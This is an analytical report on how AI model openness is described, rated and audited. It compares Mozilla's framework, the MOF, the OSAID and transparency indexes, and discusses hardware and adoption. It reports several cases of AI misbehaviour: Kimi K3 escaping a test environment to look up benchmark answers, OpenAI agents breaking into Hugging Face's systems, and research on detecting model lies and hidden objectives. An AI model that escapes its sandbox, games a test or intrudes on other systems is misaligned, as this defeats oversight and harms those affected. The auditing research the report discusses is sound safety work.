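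Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier" of cyber capabilities, which is close to marginal risk reasoning. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score, while the released version fell below it at 81 per cent. An attacker who wanted the strongest open hacking model would therefore gain little from Moonshot's release. The problem with this reasoning is that the baseline moves, and 81 per cent looks cautious only because a competitor had already scored higher.

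Moonshot may have had other motives too. InternetUA reports that a week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting tools that find software flaws automatically. Moonshot also argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, and the cuts probably reduced that benefit somewhat.

Better documentation would make such efforts easier to compare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that model cards often leave out how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power this took. Before-and-after scores, like Moonshot's, are more informative than a general statement that the developer filtered its data.

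### Proposals from the second Columbia Convening

The framework's authors had promised further work on safety, and the second Columbia Convening took it up on 19 November 2024. More than 45 experts met in San Francisco, including staff from Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA and an adviser to the US government's AI Safety Institute. Twelve of them had spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background document. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* describes proposals in five areas:

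- **Definitions of harm.** Participants wanted separate lists of hazards for particular uses, stricter accountability and clearer ways for injured people to obtain redress. They rejected the idea that any model could be safe for every purpose.
- **Safety tools.** They proposed standard tests that keep up with new models, open datasets for testing, and better guidance on which tools to use.
- **Content filters.** Their ideas included a central hub for open filters, a common way of reporting how well each one works, and a practical "cookbook" for developers.
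- **Agents.** They called for a classification of the actions agents can take, rules on liability, and thresholds at which a person must step in.
- **Public participation.** They wanted communities to help write safety tests and supply data, with proper consent and tangible rewards.

The work on filters could help developers, who currently struggle to find out whether a filter that works in English also works in, say, Swahili. Comparable test results would save each of them from investigating this separately. François and colleagues also found a shortage of safety tests for languages other than English and for models that handle images or sound.

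The proposals on agents address one of the original framework's gaps. Checking each output separately may not be enough, because an agent can take several steps that each look harmless but together cause damage. Participants discussed agents that choose a babysitter or book a holiday, where a mistake could expose private information or waste money. The concern became less hypothetical in August 2026, when, according to Constantin, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment and looking up a benchmark's answers online.

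Most of these ideas would help people trying to build safe products. François and colleagues distinguish between deliberate harm, accidents, and the use of immature systems, and the proposals are best suited to the last two. One of their examples is medical transcription software that added invented treatments to patients' records. Better tests or a doctor's review could catch such errors. An attacker who deliberately leaves out the safeguards won't consult a cookbook, and none of the five areas is mainly about stopping attackers.

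The proposals are still important, since accidents may well be more common than attacks. But they only partly answer the question Basdevant and colleagues left open about removable guardrails. Research on filtered training data has addressed that question more directly.

### Judging openness by its effects

In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) of McGill University apply a similar argument about context to openness itself. They draw on system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for dangers in how the parts of complex machines, such as aircraft and cars, work together. For example, a car's brakes and its self-driving software may both work as designed and still cause a crash if the software relies on a shorter braking distance than the brakes can achieve.

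Paris and Rismani think people make a comparable mistake when they judge openness by listing the parts a developer has released. They distinguish the properties of a release, the actions it allows and the effects people hope for. A licence that permits modification is a property, but people still can't modify the model if they can't afford the processors, and those who do modify it may not gain the independence they wanted. The researchers call such a breakdown a "failure of openness".

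One fictional example is a language model for a minority community's dialect. An organisation publishes the weights, code, training data and documentation, with licences that let anyone use, study, change and share them. It hopes local teachers, programmers and public institutions will adapt the model and gain more control over the technology in their language. Under Mozilla's framework, this release would look almost completely open.

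The attempt to adapt the model could still fail. The community may have little money and few people who know how to work with AI. Regulations may limit what it can do with its own digital infrastructure, and helpful discussions may never take place in its dialect. Some speakers may not know that "open source" means they can download the model and change it. If another organisation owns the training data, it might close later versions or refuse to remove material the community objects to. Even if local institutions adapt the model successfully, they may depend on the original developer to keep it running.

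Paris and Rismani therefore want assessors to ask who will reuse a system, for what purposes and under what conditions, and whether people can maintain it over time. A release that is useful today may not be useful in five years.

The criticism exposes an inconsistency in the framework. Basdevant and colleagues insist on context when they discuss safety but describe openness mainly through parts and attributes. They say that people want openness for different reasons and that adapting a large model is expensive, but their scheme does not record whether a particular group of people can use a release.

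The Mozilla framework is easier to apply and check than Paris and Rismani's approach, which requires local research into a community's skills, money and legal position. The findings would differ for each community and could change with the price of processors, which the developer doesn't control. Paris and Rismani offer principles and one invented case, not a tested procedure. Their questions would suit an organisation that funds a model for a known community and can consult its members before release. A general-purpose model with millions of unknown users would be much harder to assess this way.

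The invented case also includes only people with good intentions. An assessment of who will reuse a system should include attackers as well as teachers, and attackers may have more of the skills and equipment needed to adapt it. Few criminals would probably want the dialect model, but for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, an assessment based on effects would have to count both the organisations that use it to repair their software and the intruders who use it to break in.

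## How a description becomes a rating or a verdict

A complete description under the framework can contain dozens of answers. An official choosing a model for schools, or a journalist checking an advertisement's claim that a model is "open", usually needs something shorter. Several groups have written rules for turning a list of released parts into a rating or a verdict, and a model can do well under one set of rules and fail under another.

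### Gradients, scores and yes-or-no tests

Basdevant and colleagues sort earlier work on openness into gradients, scores and binary tests. A gradient ranks models as more or less open, as in Irene Solaiman's six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. A score adds up points for separate criteria, so that a model gets "7 out of 9" in one of Marda's examples. A binary test has two results, open or not open.

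A gradient helps a developer decide how to release a model, because it shows the options between keeping everything secret and publishing everything. But a single scale can't represent parts of a system that vary separately in openness. A developer who publishes the training data but keeps the weights private has no obvious place among Solaiman's levels.

A gradient without a threshold is also easy to abuse. Everything above the bottom level is open to some degree, so a company that offers only an API could truthfully say that its model isn't fully closed. In his August 2026 post for Mozilla, Surman praises the framework for treating openness "as a gradient rather than a binary". Because the framework has no scale, a company could use that language to market almost any release.

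A gradient of openness can still have thresholds. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes technology for public benefit, worked with UNICEF on such a scheme in 2023. Basdevant and colleagues report that the scheme considers code, data and model separately and defines levels of openness at which they can qualify as digital public goods.

Scores make it easy to compare many models, but they can hide which part is missing. Artificial Analysis awards up to 18 points and converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100. For access to the weights, a closed model with an ordinary API gets two points and an open-weight model gets three, so publishing the weights adds only about 5.6 points out of 100 on that criterion, although the developer may earn more for the licence. The company also averages its marks for pre-training and post-training data, so a developer who published all of one and none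 of the other could get the same data score as one who was moderately open about both. The difference would matter a great deal to someone who needs the preference data. Artificial Analysis reduces the problem by publishing the separate marks as well as the total.

Scores also depend on rules that few readers will look up. Under the Artificial Analysis method, a base model's licence or limited disclosure can limit the score of a model that another company builds on it. Cursor's Composer, for instance, could lose points because Moonshot, which made its base model, withheld information. This makes sense if the score describes what users receive, but less sense if readers take it as a judgement of Cursor's own behaviour.

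Basdevant and colleagues summarise a broader objection from EleutherAI, which argued that scoring encourages people to treat transparency as the goal, when its value lies in serving other ends, such as accountability. A company trying to raise its score will probably start with the easiest disclosures rather than the most useful ones.

Yes-or-no tests work best when a decision depends on the answer. A city can require Open Source AI in a contract, and a programmer can use an open source library without asking a lawyer about each clause. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* defends the binary answer for this reason, warning that blurring it would disrupt "the open innovation cycle". But a model with one unacceptable licence clause gets the same "no" as a model whose developer has released nothing.

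### The Model Openness Framework

The MOF combines a binary test with a ranking. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "completeness", meaning how many of a model's components the developer has released, from "openness", meaning whether those components have open licences. People often confuse the two. *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a presentation of the tool for applying the MOF, describes openness as a binary property of each component. The model as a whole then receives one of three classes, or none.

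LF AI & Data, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts AI projects, sets out the working rules in *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024). Under these rules, an open licence must let anyone use, study, modify and redistribute the component for any purpose. Each class includes everything in the class below it.

| Class | What the developer must add | What users can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
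| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report or research paper, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use the model, fine-tune it and build products |
| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, inference and evaluation; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools | Understand the training and check the reported test results |
| I, Open Science | Research paper, datasets, data-processing code, intermediate checkpoints | Audit the whole process and reproduce a similar model |

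To find a model's class, the developer lists everything it made for the model, matches the list to the MOF's components and checks each licence. The model belongs in the highest class whose requirements it fully meets. If the weights have a restrictive licence, the model doesn't qualify for any of the three classes, however much else the developer has published.

White and colleagues apply this rule to BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration. Its OpenRAIL licence forbids certain uses, so they call the model "source-available" rather than open. They note that BLOOM is classed as open on Solaiman's gradient.

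"The Model Openness Framework" argues that classes are more meaningful than an index because they guide developers towards the essential parts. This seems right. The developer of a Class III model can see that it needs to publish its training and evaluation code to move up. Under an index, a developer with 62 points out of 100 could gain three more from disclosures that few people want. Under the framework, a developer also can't make up for missing weights with extra documents.

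Data is the main exception to the licensing rule. Class I requires the datasets but accepts them under any licence or none, because most pre-training data contains other people's copyrighted work. A participant in the Open Source Initiative's forum discussion *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* objected that even the MOF's top class therefore doesn't require open data. The exception makes Class I achievable for large language models, but it means users may be able to inspect a dataset without having the right to reuse it. White and colleagues contradict this exception in their section on limitations, where they state that the MOF requires openly licensed data.

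The treatment of supporting libraries and tools in Class II is also inconsistent. The specification's summary includes them without marking them as optional, but White and colleagues and Le Hors mark them as optional. Under the detailed rules, developers "should" release such tools but "must" release any they created themselves. The specification also requires a LICENSE file with every model. If assessors enforced this strictly, they would reject nearly all the permissively labelled models that Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues examined in 2026.

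### The MOF as a layer over Mozilla's framework

In an appendix, Basdevant and colleagues map the MOF's 17 items onto their own diagram and call the MOF a "normative layer". The MOF specifies which components in the diagram a developer must release, and on what terms.

Suppose an assessor uses Mozilla's framework to describe a model whose final weights are downloadable under Apache 2.0, whose architecture is public, and whose pre-training data the developer has withheld. The assessor then compares this description with the MOF's list. The weights and architecture meet two of the requirements for Class III, and the missing data rules out Class I. Someone with different needs could apply different rules to the same description. A hospital might require a red-teaming report and permission to run the model on its own machines, but not need the checkpoints.

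Both schemes have seventeen entries, but they don't match exactly. Mozilla's seventeen narrower components are all datasets, code or weights. The MOF's list includes five kinds of document, such as the model card and the research paper, and a configuration file that records what the release contains. Each document in the MOF is a component that needs its own licence, whereas Mozilla's framework treats documentation as an attribute of other parts.

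The MOF is coarser about data. Its single "datasets" component covers the data for pre-training, fine-tuning and preference training, which Mozilla's framework lists separately. A developer who published everything except the preference data would fill most of the dataset boxes in Mozilla's framework but miss the MOF's Class I. The resulting Class II badge alone wouldn't show how close the developer had come.

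Much of Mozilla's system stack has no counterpart in the MOF. White and colleagues exclude safety, security, red teaming and the components for serving a model to users, so a buyer shouldn't take "Class I" as a rating of the product built around the model.

White and colleagues also tell developers to leave any component without an open licence out of the configuration file. If Moonshot wrote such a file for Kimi K3, the file wouldn't mention the weights, even though anyone can download them. This might suit a company looking for parts it can safely use, but the file would be a poor description of the release.

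Basdevant and colleagues place the MOF among the binary approaches, even though it has three classes. White and colleagues would probably agree. They warn readers not to mistake the classes for a gradient of openness, because a model must be open to get any class.

### The Open Source AI Definition as a test

The OSAID has only one level. According to the text published by the Open Source Initiative, users can exercise the four freedoms only if they have what the Initiative calls the preferred form for making modifications:

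- **Parameters.** The developer must provide the weights on terms approved by the Initiative.
- **Code.** The developer must publish the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under approved licences.
- **Data information.** The developer must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected and labelled it.

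These requirements still apply when a developer claims only that the weights are open source. The Initiative says that "Open Source weights" must come with the code and data information used to produce them. A weights file released alone under Apache 2.0 therefore doesn't qualify, even though its licence is open source.

The MOF helped shape the Open Source Initiative's definition. In a checklist written by volunteers, the Initiative describes the definition's requirements as a threshold laid over the MOF's classes. These requirements don't match any one class. They include data-processing code, which the MOF requires only for Class I, but they allow a developer to describe data that nobody can legally share.

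A buyer can't tell from a Class II rating under the MOF whether a model is Open Source AI. A medical model released with all its code, its weights and a thorough description of the confidential patient records it was trained on could pass the OSAID but reach only Class II. Another Class II model could fail the OSAID because its developer published only a short data card and no data-processing code.

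While drafting the definition, the Initiative had volunteers try it on existing models. Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the results:

| Result in the trial | Models |
| --- | --- |
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 |
| Would probably pass with different licences or terms | BLOOM, Starcoder2, Falcon |
| Failed | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

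Under the finished definition, neither the middle group nor the last group is Open Source AI. This binary answer discards the difference between them. BLOOM's developers, in the middle group, might have needed only to change the licence, whereas some models in the last group also lacked required components.

The Initiative says these results were part of a learning process and not certifications. It will review legal documents but not individual AI systems, just as it approves software licences without inspecting every program. This works for software because an approved licence on complete source code mostly settles whether a program is open source. For AI, somebody also has to decide whether a description of the data is detailed enough. The developer, a customer and a regulator might each decide differently, and the Initiative won't choose between them.

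Assessors could also disagree about a developer that withholds data it could lawfully share. The Initiative's statements on that point differ, so a strict assessor could fail a model that another would pass.

### The transparency and openness indexes

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than openness. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with 34 on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on what happens after release. Publishing the weights satisfies one indicator, and publishing code for training and running the model satisfies another. Many of the rest concern matters such as energy use, pay for data workers and government contracts.

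A company can therefore score well while keeping its weights secret. Writer, which sells AI to businesses and has a closed flagship model, was among the top three. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both publish weights. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the index's results, reports that openness correlates with transparency but isn't sufficient for it. The correlation depends heavily on IBM. The published figures imply an average score of about 50 for the five open-weight developers and about 35 for the eight others, but without IBM the open-weight average drops to about 39. With so few companies, the results give little reason to expect the next open-weight developer to be more transparent than its closed rivals.

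Scores from different years are also hard to compare. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had replaced the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. Some of the decline did come from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The total doesn't show how much of the decline came from reduced disclosure and how much from stricter indicators.

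Scores also depend on whether a company cooperates. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. For six others, including Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the researchers gathered the information themselves, partly with the help of an AI agent. A low score could therefore mean that a company keeps secrets or that it didn't spend much time answering the questions. The difference may not matter to a member of the public, but it would matter to a regulator deciding what to demand.

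The European Open Source AI Index is closer to the subject of Mozilla's framework because it rates models. Its founders, Mark Dingemanse and Andreas Liesenfeld, began in July 2023 with a table called Opening Up ChatGPT, which soon covered more than 50 models. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) explain that many people didn't want to read such a large table and needed advice for a particular purpose, such as choosing a model for education. They designed the European index to give that advice. A new version came out on 27 August 2026 (European Open Source AI Index, 2026).

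The original table marked each criterion as closed, partly open or fully open, though "partly open" covers a wide range. According to Basdevant and colleagues, the criteria covered whether code, data and weights were available, how good the documentation was, and how people could access the model. The table marked the base model separately from the later training on human feedback, so readers can see when an otherwise open model is built on a base model with secret data.

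### Three releases under the same rules

The first OLMo models, Kimi K3, and Meta's Muse Glimmer show how much the methods can differ. The table describes each release as of the date shown.

| | OLMo, February 2024 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Muse Glimmer, early September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Published, with more than 500 intermediate versions | Published in compressed form | Announced but not published |
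| Terms for the weights | Acceptable to the Initiative's volunteers | Large hosting companies need Moonshot's agreement | Apache 2.0 announced |
| Code | Training and evaluation code published | Some infrastructure published, but not enough to rebuild the model | Not decisive |
| Training data | Published in full | Not decisive | Not decisive |
| Solaiman's gradient | Fully open | Downloadable | Not yet downloadable |
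| MOF | Probably Class I | No class | No class |
| OSAID | Passed the volunteers' trial | Fails | Fails |

OLMo's developers also published its optimiser states, which the Model Openness Framework (MOF) requires. OLMo is probably in Class I, but this is uncertain because the MOF also requires an open licence for each document, and a strict assessor could reject a release over an unlicensed model card. Later Olmo models would get the same result only if the Allen Institute released the same parts with them.

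Kimi K3's licence fails the OSAID's requirement that people can use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", because Moonshot requires large hosting companies to ask. White and colleagues also exclude projects that add restrictions to an open licence, as Moonshot did with the MIT licence. Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, would fail too if Moonshot kept those conditions.

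The assessor can stop there, since nothing Moonshot published about K3's training data could change the result. This saves work, but K3 gets the same "no" as a model available only through an API, even though K3's users have far more control.

Muse Glimmer had the opposite problem in early September. Its terms were acceptable, but its weights hadn't been published. Publishing the weights would put the model on the same level of Solaiman's gradient as K3, but the model wouldn't satisfy the OSAID unless Meta also released the training code and data information.

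Whether Muse Glimmer could then reach Class III would depend partly on how an assessor reads the MOF specification, which requires developers to provide the final weights and the optimiser state "when applicable". One assessor might argue that nearly every neural network has an optimiser state, so a release without one gets no class. Another might decide that the optimiser state isn't applicable when people only want to run or fine-tune the finished model. The first reading would probably exclude most commercial open-weight models, which seems odd for a class that White and colleagues present as the entry point.

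The Foundation Model Transparency Index can't settle the comparison because Meta is the only one of the three developers with a score in the 2025 edition. That score, roughly 30, predates Muse Glimmer.

### Openwashing

Openwashing means calling a product open while withholding what the word implies. People need to agree on what "open" implies before they can accuse a company of openwashing, so a purely descriptive framework can't prove the charge, though it can supply the evidence. For example, if a company advertises an "open" assistant, a list of the assistant's parts shows what outsiders get.

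Llama 2 is one of the clearer cases of openwashing, because Meta promoted it as open source even though the licence restricted who could use it and for what. The MOF's rules and the Initiative's trial both exclude it, and OpenUK's *AI Openness* calls it "never open source". Moonshot's licence for K3 also fails both tests, but this isn't openwashing because Moonshot accurately calls K3 "open weight".

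Other accusations depend more on the accuser's standard. The title of the European Open Source AI Index's *Why open source generative AI must include full access to training data* sets a stricter standard than the OSAID. By that standard, a model that qualified through data information would be falsely labelled as open source. The Index has also accused Proton, the encrypted email company, of setting "a new record in open-washing" with its Lumo assistant. It calls Google's BERT, a language model from 2018, the "original sin" of the practice. Google released BERT six years before the Initiative defined Open Source AI, so it's harder to say which rule the company broke.

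White and colleagues attribute some mislabelling to confusion about licences, and cite a finding that about 65 per cent of models on Hugging Face had no licence. A clear list of requirements would help developers who mislabel by mistake more than public criticism would.

The Model Openness Framework (MOF) would do less to restrain a company that intends to mislead. Developers assess their own models under the MOF and receive a badge, and members of the public can file a dispute. White and colleagues rely on fear of a damaged reputation to keep developers honest. Still, a developer who claims Class I has to list specific files, and checking whether a dataset exists is much easier than arguing about whether a model is "open".

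### Openness beyond a list of parts

Even an accurate rating may leave out much of what people hope to get from openness. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) compared how academic fields use the word. They collected 224,123 article abstracts, used software to group them into 80 topics, and identified 98 concepts, including open science, open markets and open surgery. They then read definitions of each concept and sorted what they found under interactivity, freedom and inclusiveness.

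Access is only one part of interactivity, alongside inspection, distribution, reuse and collaboration. Paris and colleagues argue that discussions of AI usually treat collaboration as a benefit of openness rather than part of its meaning. The OSAID, for instance, mentions collaborative improvement as a benefit but doesn't require anyone to build or maintain a system collaboratively. A model could reach Class I even if a company developed it in secret, published every part under an open licence and refused all suggestions for the next version.

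Paris and colleagues cite BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, as an example of many people building large datasets and models together. Yet the MOF gives BLOOM no class because of its licence. Someone who values participation could reasonably consider BLOOM more open than a corporate model with better legal terms.

The method is limited because people may use one word for unrelated things. The openness of a fractured bone, for example, tells us little about what a software company should publish. The comparison helps identify neglected questions, such as who can take part in a project and who makes its decisions, but it doesn't show that these belong in the same rating as licences and datasets. They might be better as a separate rating, since a buyer who only wants to run a model may not care who took part in developing it.

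Nobel and colleagues also focus on components but reject a single measure. They propose "differential openness", under which a system might be very open in its weights, partly open in its documentation and closed in its data. They link openness to who controls AI, who benefits from it and who is responsible when it fails. Placing each component on its own spectrum suits those questions because different organisations often control the chips, the data and the finished model.

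This approach avoids the hidden trade-offs of a score and records differences that a yes-or-no test leaves out. However, it can't rank two systems unless one is at least as open as the other in every respect. OLMo is more open than Kimi K3 on data, code and licence, so the two are easy to compare. If one developer publishes its data and another publishes its weights, somebody has to decide which matters more for the purpose at hand.

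### Whether two assessors would agree

A rating is of limited use if it depends on who assigns it. The simplest check would be to have separate teams rate the same releases and then compare the results. White and colleagues don't report such a trial for the MOF. The Initiative's account of its volunteers' work gives the verdicts but not how often the volunteers disagreed.

Most of the schemes rely on correction instead. The Foundation Model Transparency Index team discusses its findings with companies, which can clarify their practices or disclose more. This catches mistakes, but companies have more reason to challenge a score that is too low than one that is too high. The MOF's dispute process has the opposite bias, because outsiders are more likely to complain about an undeserved badge than about a missing one.

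The choice of method affects how much a disagreement between assessors matters. The specification's table lists fifteen required items for Class I. Suppose two assessors agree on each item 95 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are independent. The chance that they agree on all fifteen is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. They might still choose the same class, since a disputed item may not decide the result. But for a nearly complete release, a single disagreement over a data card could move it from Class I to no class.

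In a score of 100 indicators, a disagreement about one of them, such as whether the data is available, would change the total by one point. This makes the score more stable but doesn't make the assessors more accurate. Two assessors could also disagree about the data and still reach the same total, so a test of agreement would have to compare their answers for each component as well as the final results.

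## Who can build, audit and compete

In his August 2026 post, Surman argues that openness decides who can build, audit and compete in AI. The claim is strongest for auditing, where lack of access to the weights and data is often the main obstacle. People who want to build or compete also need processors, money and customers, which a licence doesn't provide.

### The hardware a download requires

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in memory. The memory needed is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. Each weight takes up two bytes at 16 bits, or half a byte when heavily compressed to 4 bits.

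| Model | Precision | Memory for the weights | Processors with 80 GB each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion weights | 16 bits | 140 GB | 2 |
| 70 billion weights | 4 bits | 35 GB | 1 |
| 1 trillion weights | 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 25 |
| 1 trillion weights | 4 bits | 500 GB | 7 |

NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Newer processors have more, so fewer are needed. Even the most expensive gaming cards tend to have about 32 gigabytes, which is slightly too little for the compressed 70-billion-weight model. The compressed trillion-weight model needs most of the memory in a server with eight H100s.

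The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is bigger still. It has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). This saves a lot of computing power but hardly any memory, because the next token may need a different 104 billion. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires the memory of eighteen H100s.

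These figures are minimums. Each conversation also needs its own temporary memory, so a company with thousands of simultaneous users needs many more processors than one with ten. Changing a model takes more memory than running it. Fine-tuning all the weights typically requires around 16 bytes per weight, or about 1.1 terabytes for a 70-billion-weight model, because the training program also stores the next adjustments to the weights and a record of recent ones. Adapters such as LoRA avoid most of this extra memory, which is a large part of why people use them.

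People with modest equipment can still build useful things with smaller models. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. The best one for a single processor scored 23 points below the top. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware are a year or less behind the most capable models (*Open-weight models*). That is good enough for many products. Krikorian's examples in the Mozilla report include an app that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves for farmers in East Africa, using a model that runs on the phone without a signal.

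Anyone who wants to use a larger model without buying the processors can pay a hosting company to run it. The customer still depends on a provider, but less than with a closed model, because another company can host the same weights if the first raises its prices or shuts down.

### From trying a model to relying on it

A survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData suggests that many developers try open models and then don't put them into service. The two organisations questioned 1,494 developers in May 2026, all of whom were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* gives these results:

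| | Open models | Closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
| Users who have reached the pilot stage | 60% | 65% |
| Users who run them in production | 51% | 63% |

Half of the developers used both open and closed models, 29 per cent used only open ones and 21 per cent used only closed ones. Open models therefore led in adoption, by 79 per cent to 71 per cent, but were slightly behind in production, which means that a finished product relies on the model. Multiplying the first row by the last shows that about 40 per cent of all the developers had an open model in production and about 45 per cent had a closed one.

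Some of the difference may reflect how easy open models are to try. A developer who downloads five and keeps none still counts as a user, while someone who pays for a closed model probably already has a product in mind.

The most common obstacle was the cost of computing and infrastructure, which 27 per cent of respondents named. Others were security, privacy or compliance (26 per cent), maintenance and updates (24 per cent), the difficulty of deploying and scaling a model (23 per cent) and a lack of specialised support (22 per cent). Only 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough, and 12 per cent reported no major problems. In South Asia, 39 per cent of respondents cited security and compliance, compared with 18 per cent in Greater China, where people also use open models more.

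Mozilla gives a sample of 1,411 for this question. That is more than the roughly 1,180 people who were using open models, so some answers apparently came from people who had stopped using them or never started.

SlashData blames the production gap on the tools around open models. Its main evidence is that 73 per cent of large companies have closed models in production, against 54 per cent of small ones, while the rate for open models stays between 53 and 57 per cent across company sizes. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the problem, large companies would have solved it. Mozilla adds that developers who gave up on open models were more likely than those who stayed to name operational problems, but about as likely to name cost or compliance.

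This is reasonable evidence, though it doesn't rule out other explanations. Large companies may want a supplier they can hold responsible when something goes wrong. Closed providers usually offer security certifications and promise not to keep customers' data, which a legal department may value more than better deployment software. The comparison by company size also uses a smaller group, 954 professional developers.

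Mozilla has an interest in concluding that open models mostly lack good tools. Its subsidiary Mozilla.ai makes what Mozilla describes as a unified set of open source tools for building and testing AI agents, and llamafile, a program for running models on a personal computer. The raw percentages are less suspect, particularly because the production gap is awkward for an organisation that promotes open models.

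### What auditors can find out

Auditors usually divide access to a model into levels. With black-box access, they can send the model requests and read its answers, as through an ordinary API. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model calculates while processing a request.

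The meaning of "white-box access" varies between papers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data, source code and internal documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after something has gone wrong, counts training data as part of white-box access. It uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a product's logs and instructions but not the model's weights. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore has white-box access by the first paper's definition, but nobody outside Moonshot does by the second's. A list of components like the one in Mozilla's framework avoids this problem.

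The table sorts some typical audit questions by the access an auditor needs.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
| --- | --- |
| Does the model treat two groups of people differently? | An API and enough queries |
| How close did the model come to giving a dangerous answer? | Probabilities for each word, which some APIs supply |
| Do the model's activations suggest that a reply is a lie? | Weights, or special access to activations |
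| Can further training undo the model's refusals? | Weights, or permission to fine-tune freely |
| Did the developer train the model on the test questions? | Training data |
| Which documents led the model to a false belief? | Weights and training data, ideally with checkpoints |
| Why did a company's agent delete a customer's files? | That company's logs, instructions and records of the agent's actions |

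API access is enough for much useful work, but testers who rely on it can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier research in which black-box methods proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (requests that get around a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). Testers who have the weights can alter the model's activations directly and uncover weaknesses that ordinary questions wouldn't.

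In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much each kind of access helps. They used a small neural network as a simulated auditor and independently varied how far inside a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. In this study, "data" means queries and the model's responses to them, not its training data.

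In the fairness experiment, the auditor had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a lending model approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 45 per cent from the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and measured how far an auditor's estimates were from the true gaps. More queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates more than seeing inside the model did.

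The result was different when the auditor had to detect cheating. The developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, for example to make a biased model look fair. Access to the model's internals was decisive, presumably because a false answer can look normal on its own.

In the last experiment, the auditor looked for lies told by four open-weight language models, the largest with 72 billion weights. Access to one layer of activations helped a lot, but access to more added little. On types of lie the auditor hadn't been trained on, extra access didn't always help, but a larger auditing network still did.

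Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes substitute one resource for another. A company that refuses to reveal a model's internals might allow far more queries instead, which would be a reasonable substitute in a discrimination audit but a poor one if the auditor suspects the company of cheating. Two of the three experiments used small models the researchers built themselves, so the exact amounts of one resource needed to replace another may not carry over to a frontier system. A better auditing method might also need fewer resources.

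The clearest evidence that access to training data helps auditors comes from an auditing game that Goyal and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work. A team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, and a team limited to an API did not. This comparison can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more. The OLMo experiment on learning and forgetting is more specific evidence for the value of data access, since it would hardly have worked without the training data.

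Closed developers can give auditors everything on the list, but they choose the auditors and the terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven agreed questions, couldn't query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. If a model's weights are published, a university group can examine it for as long as it likes and publish its findings without anyone's approval.

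How open a model is strongly affects who can audit it. But most of the strongest models are closed, and an auditor can learn little about Claude by studying Kimi K3.1 Pro. Auditors of a product built on open weights also still depend on the company behind it for the product's logs and instructions.

### How far open models trail

Competition depends first on whether open models are good enough to replace closed ones. In September, Mozilla reported that open models had "caught up on capability and price". It said the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, at 60 per cent of the price. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats a similar gap, 3 per cent, from Mozilla's first edition.

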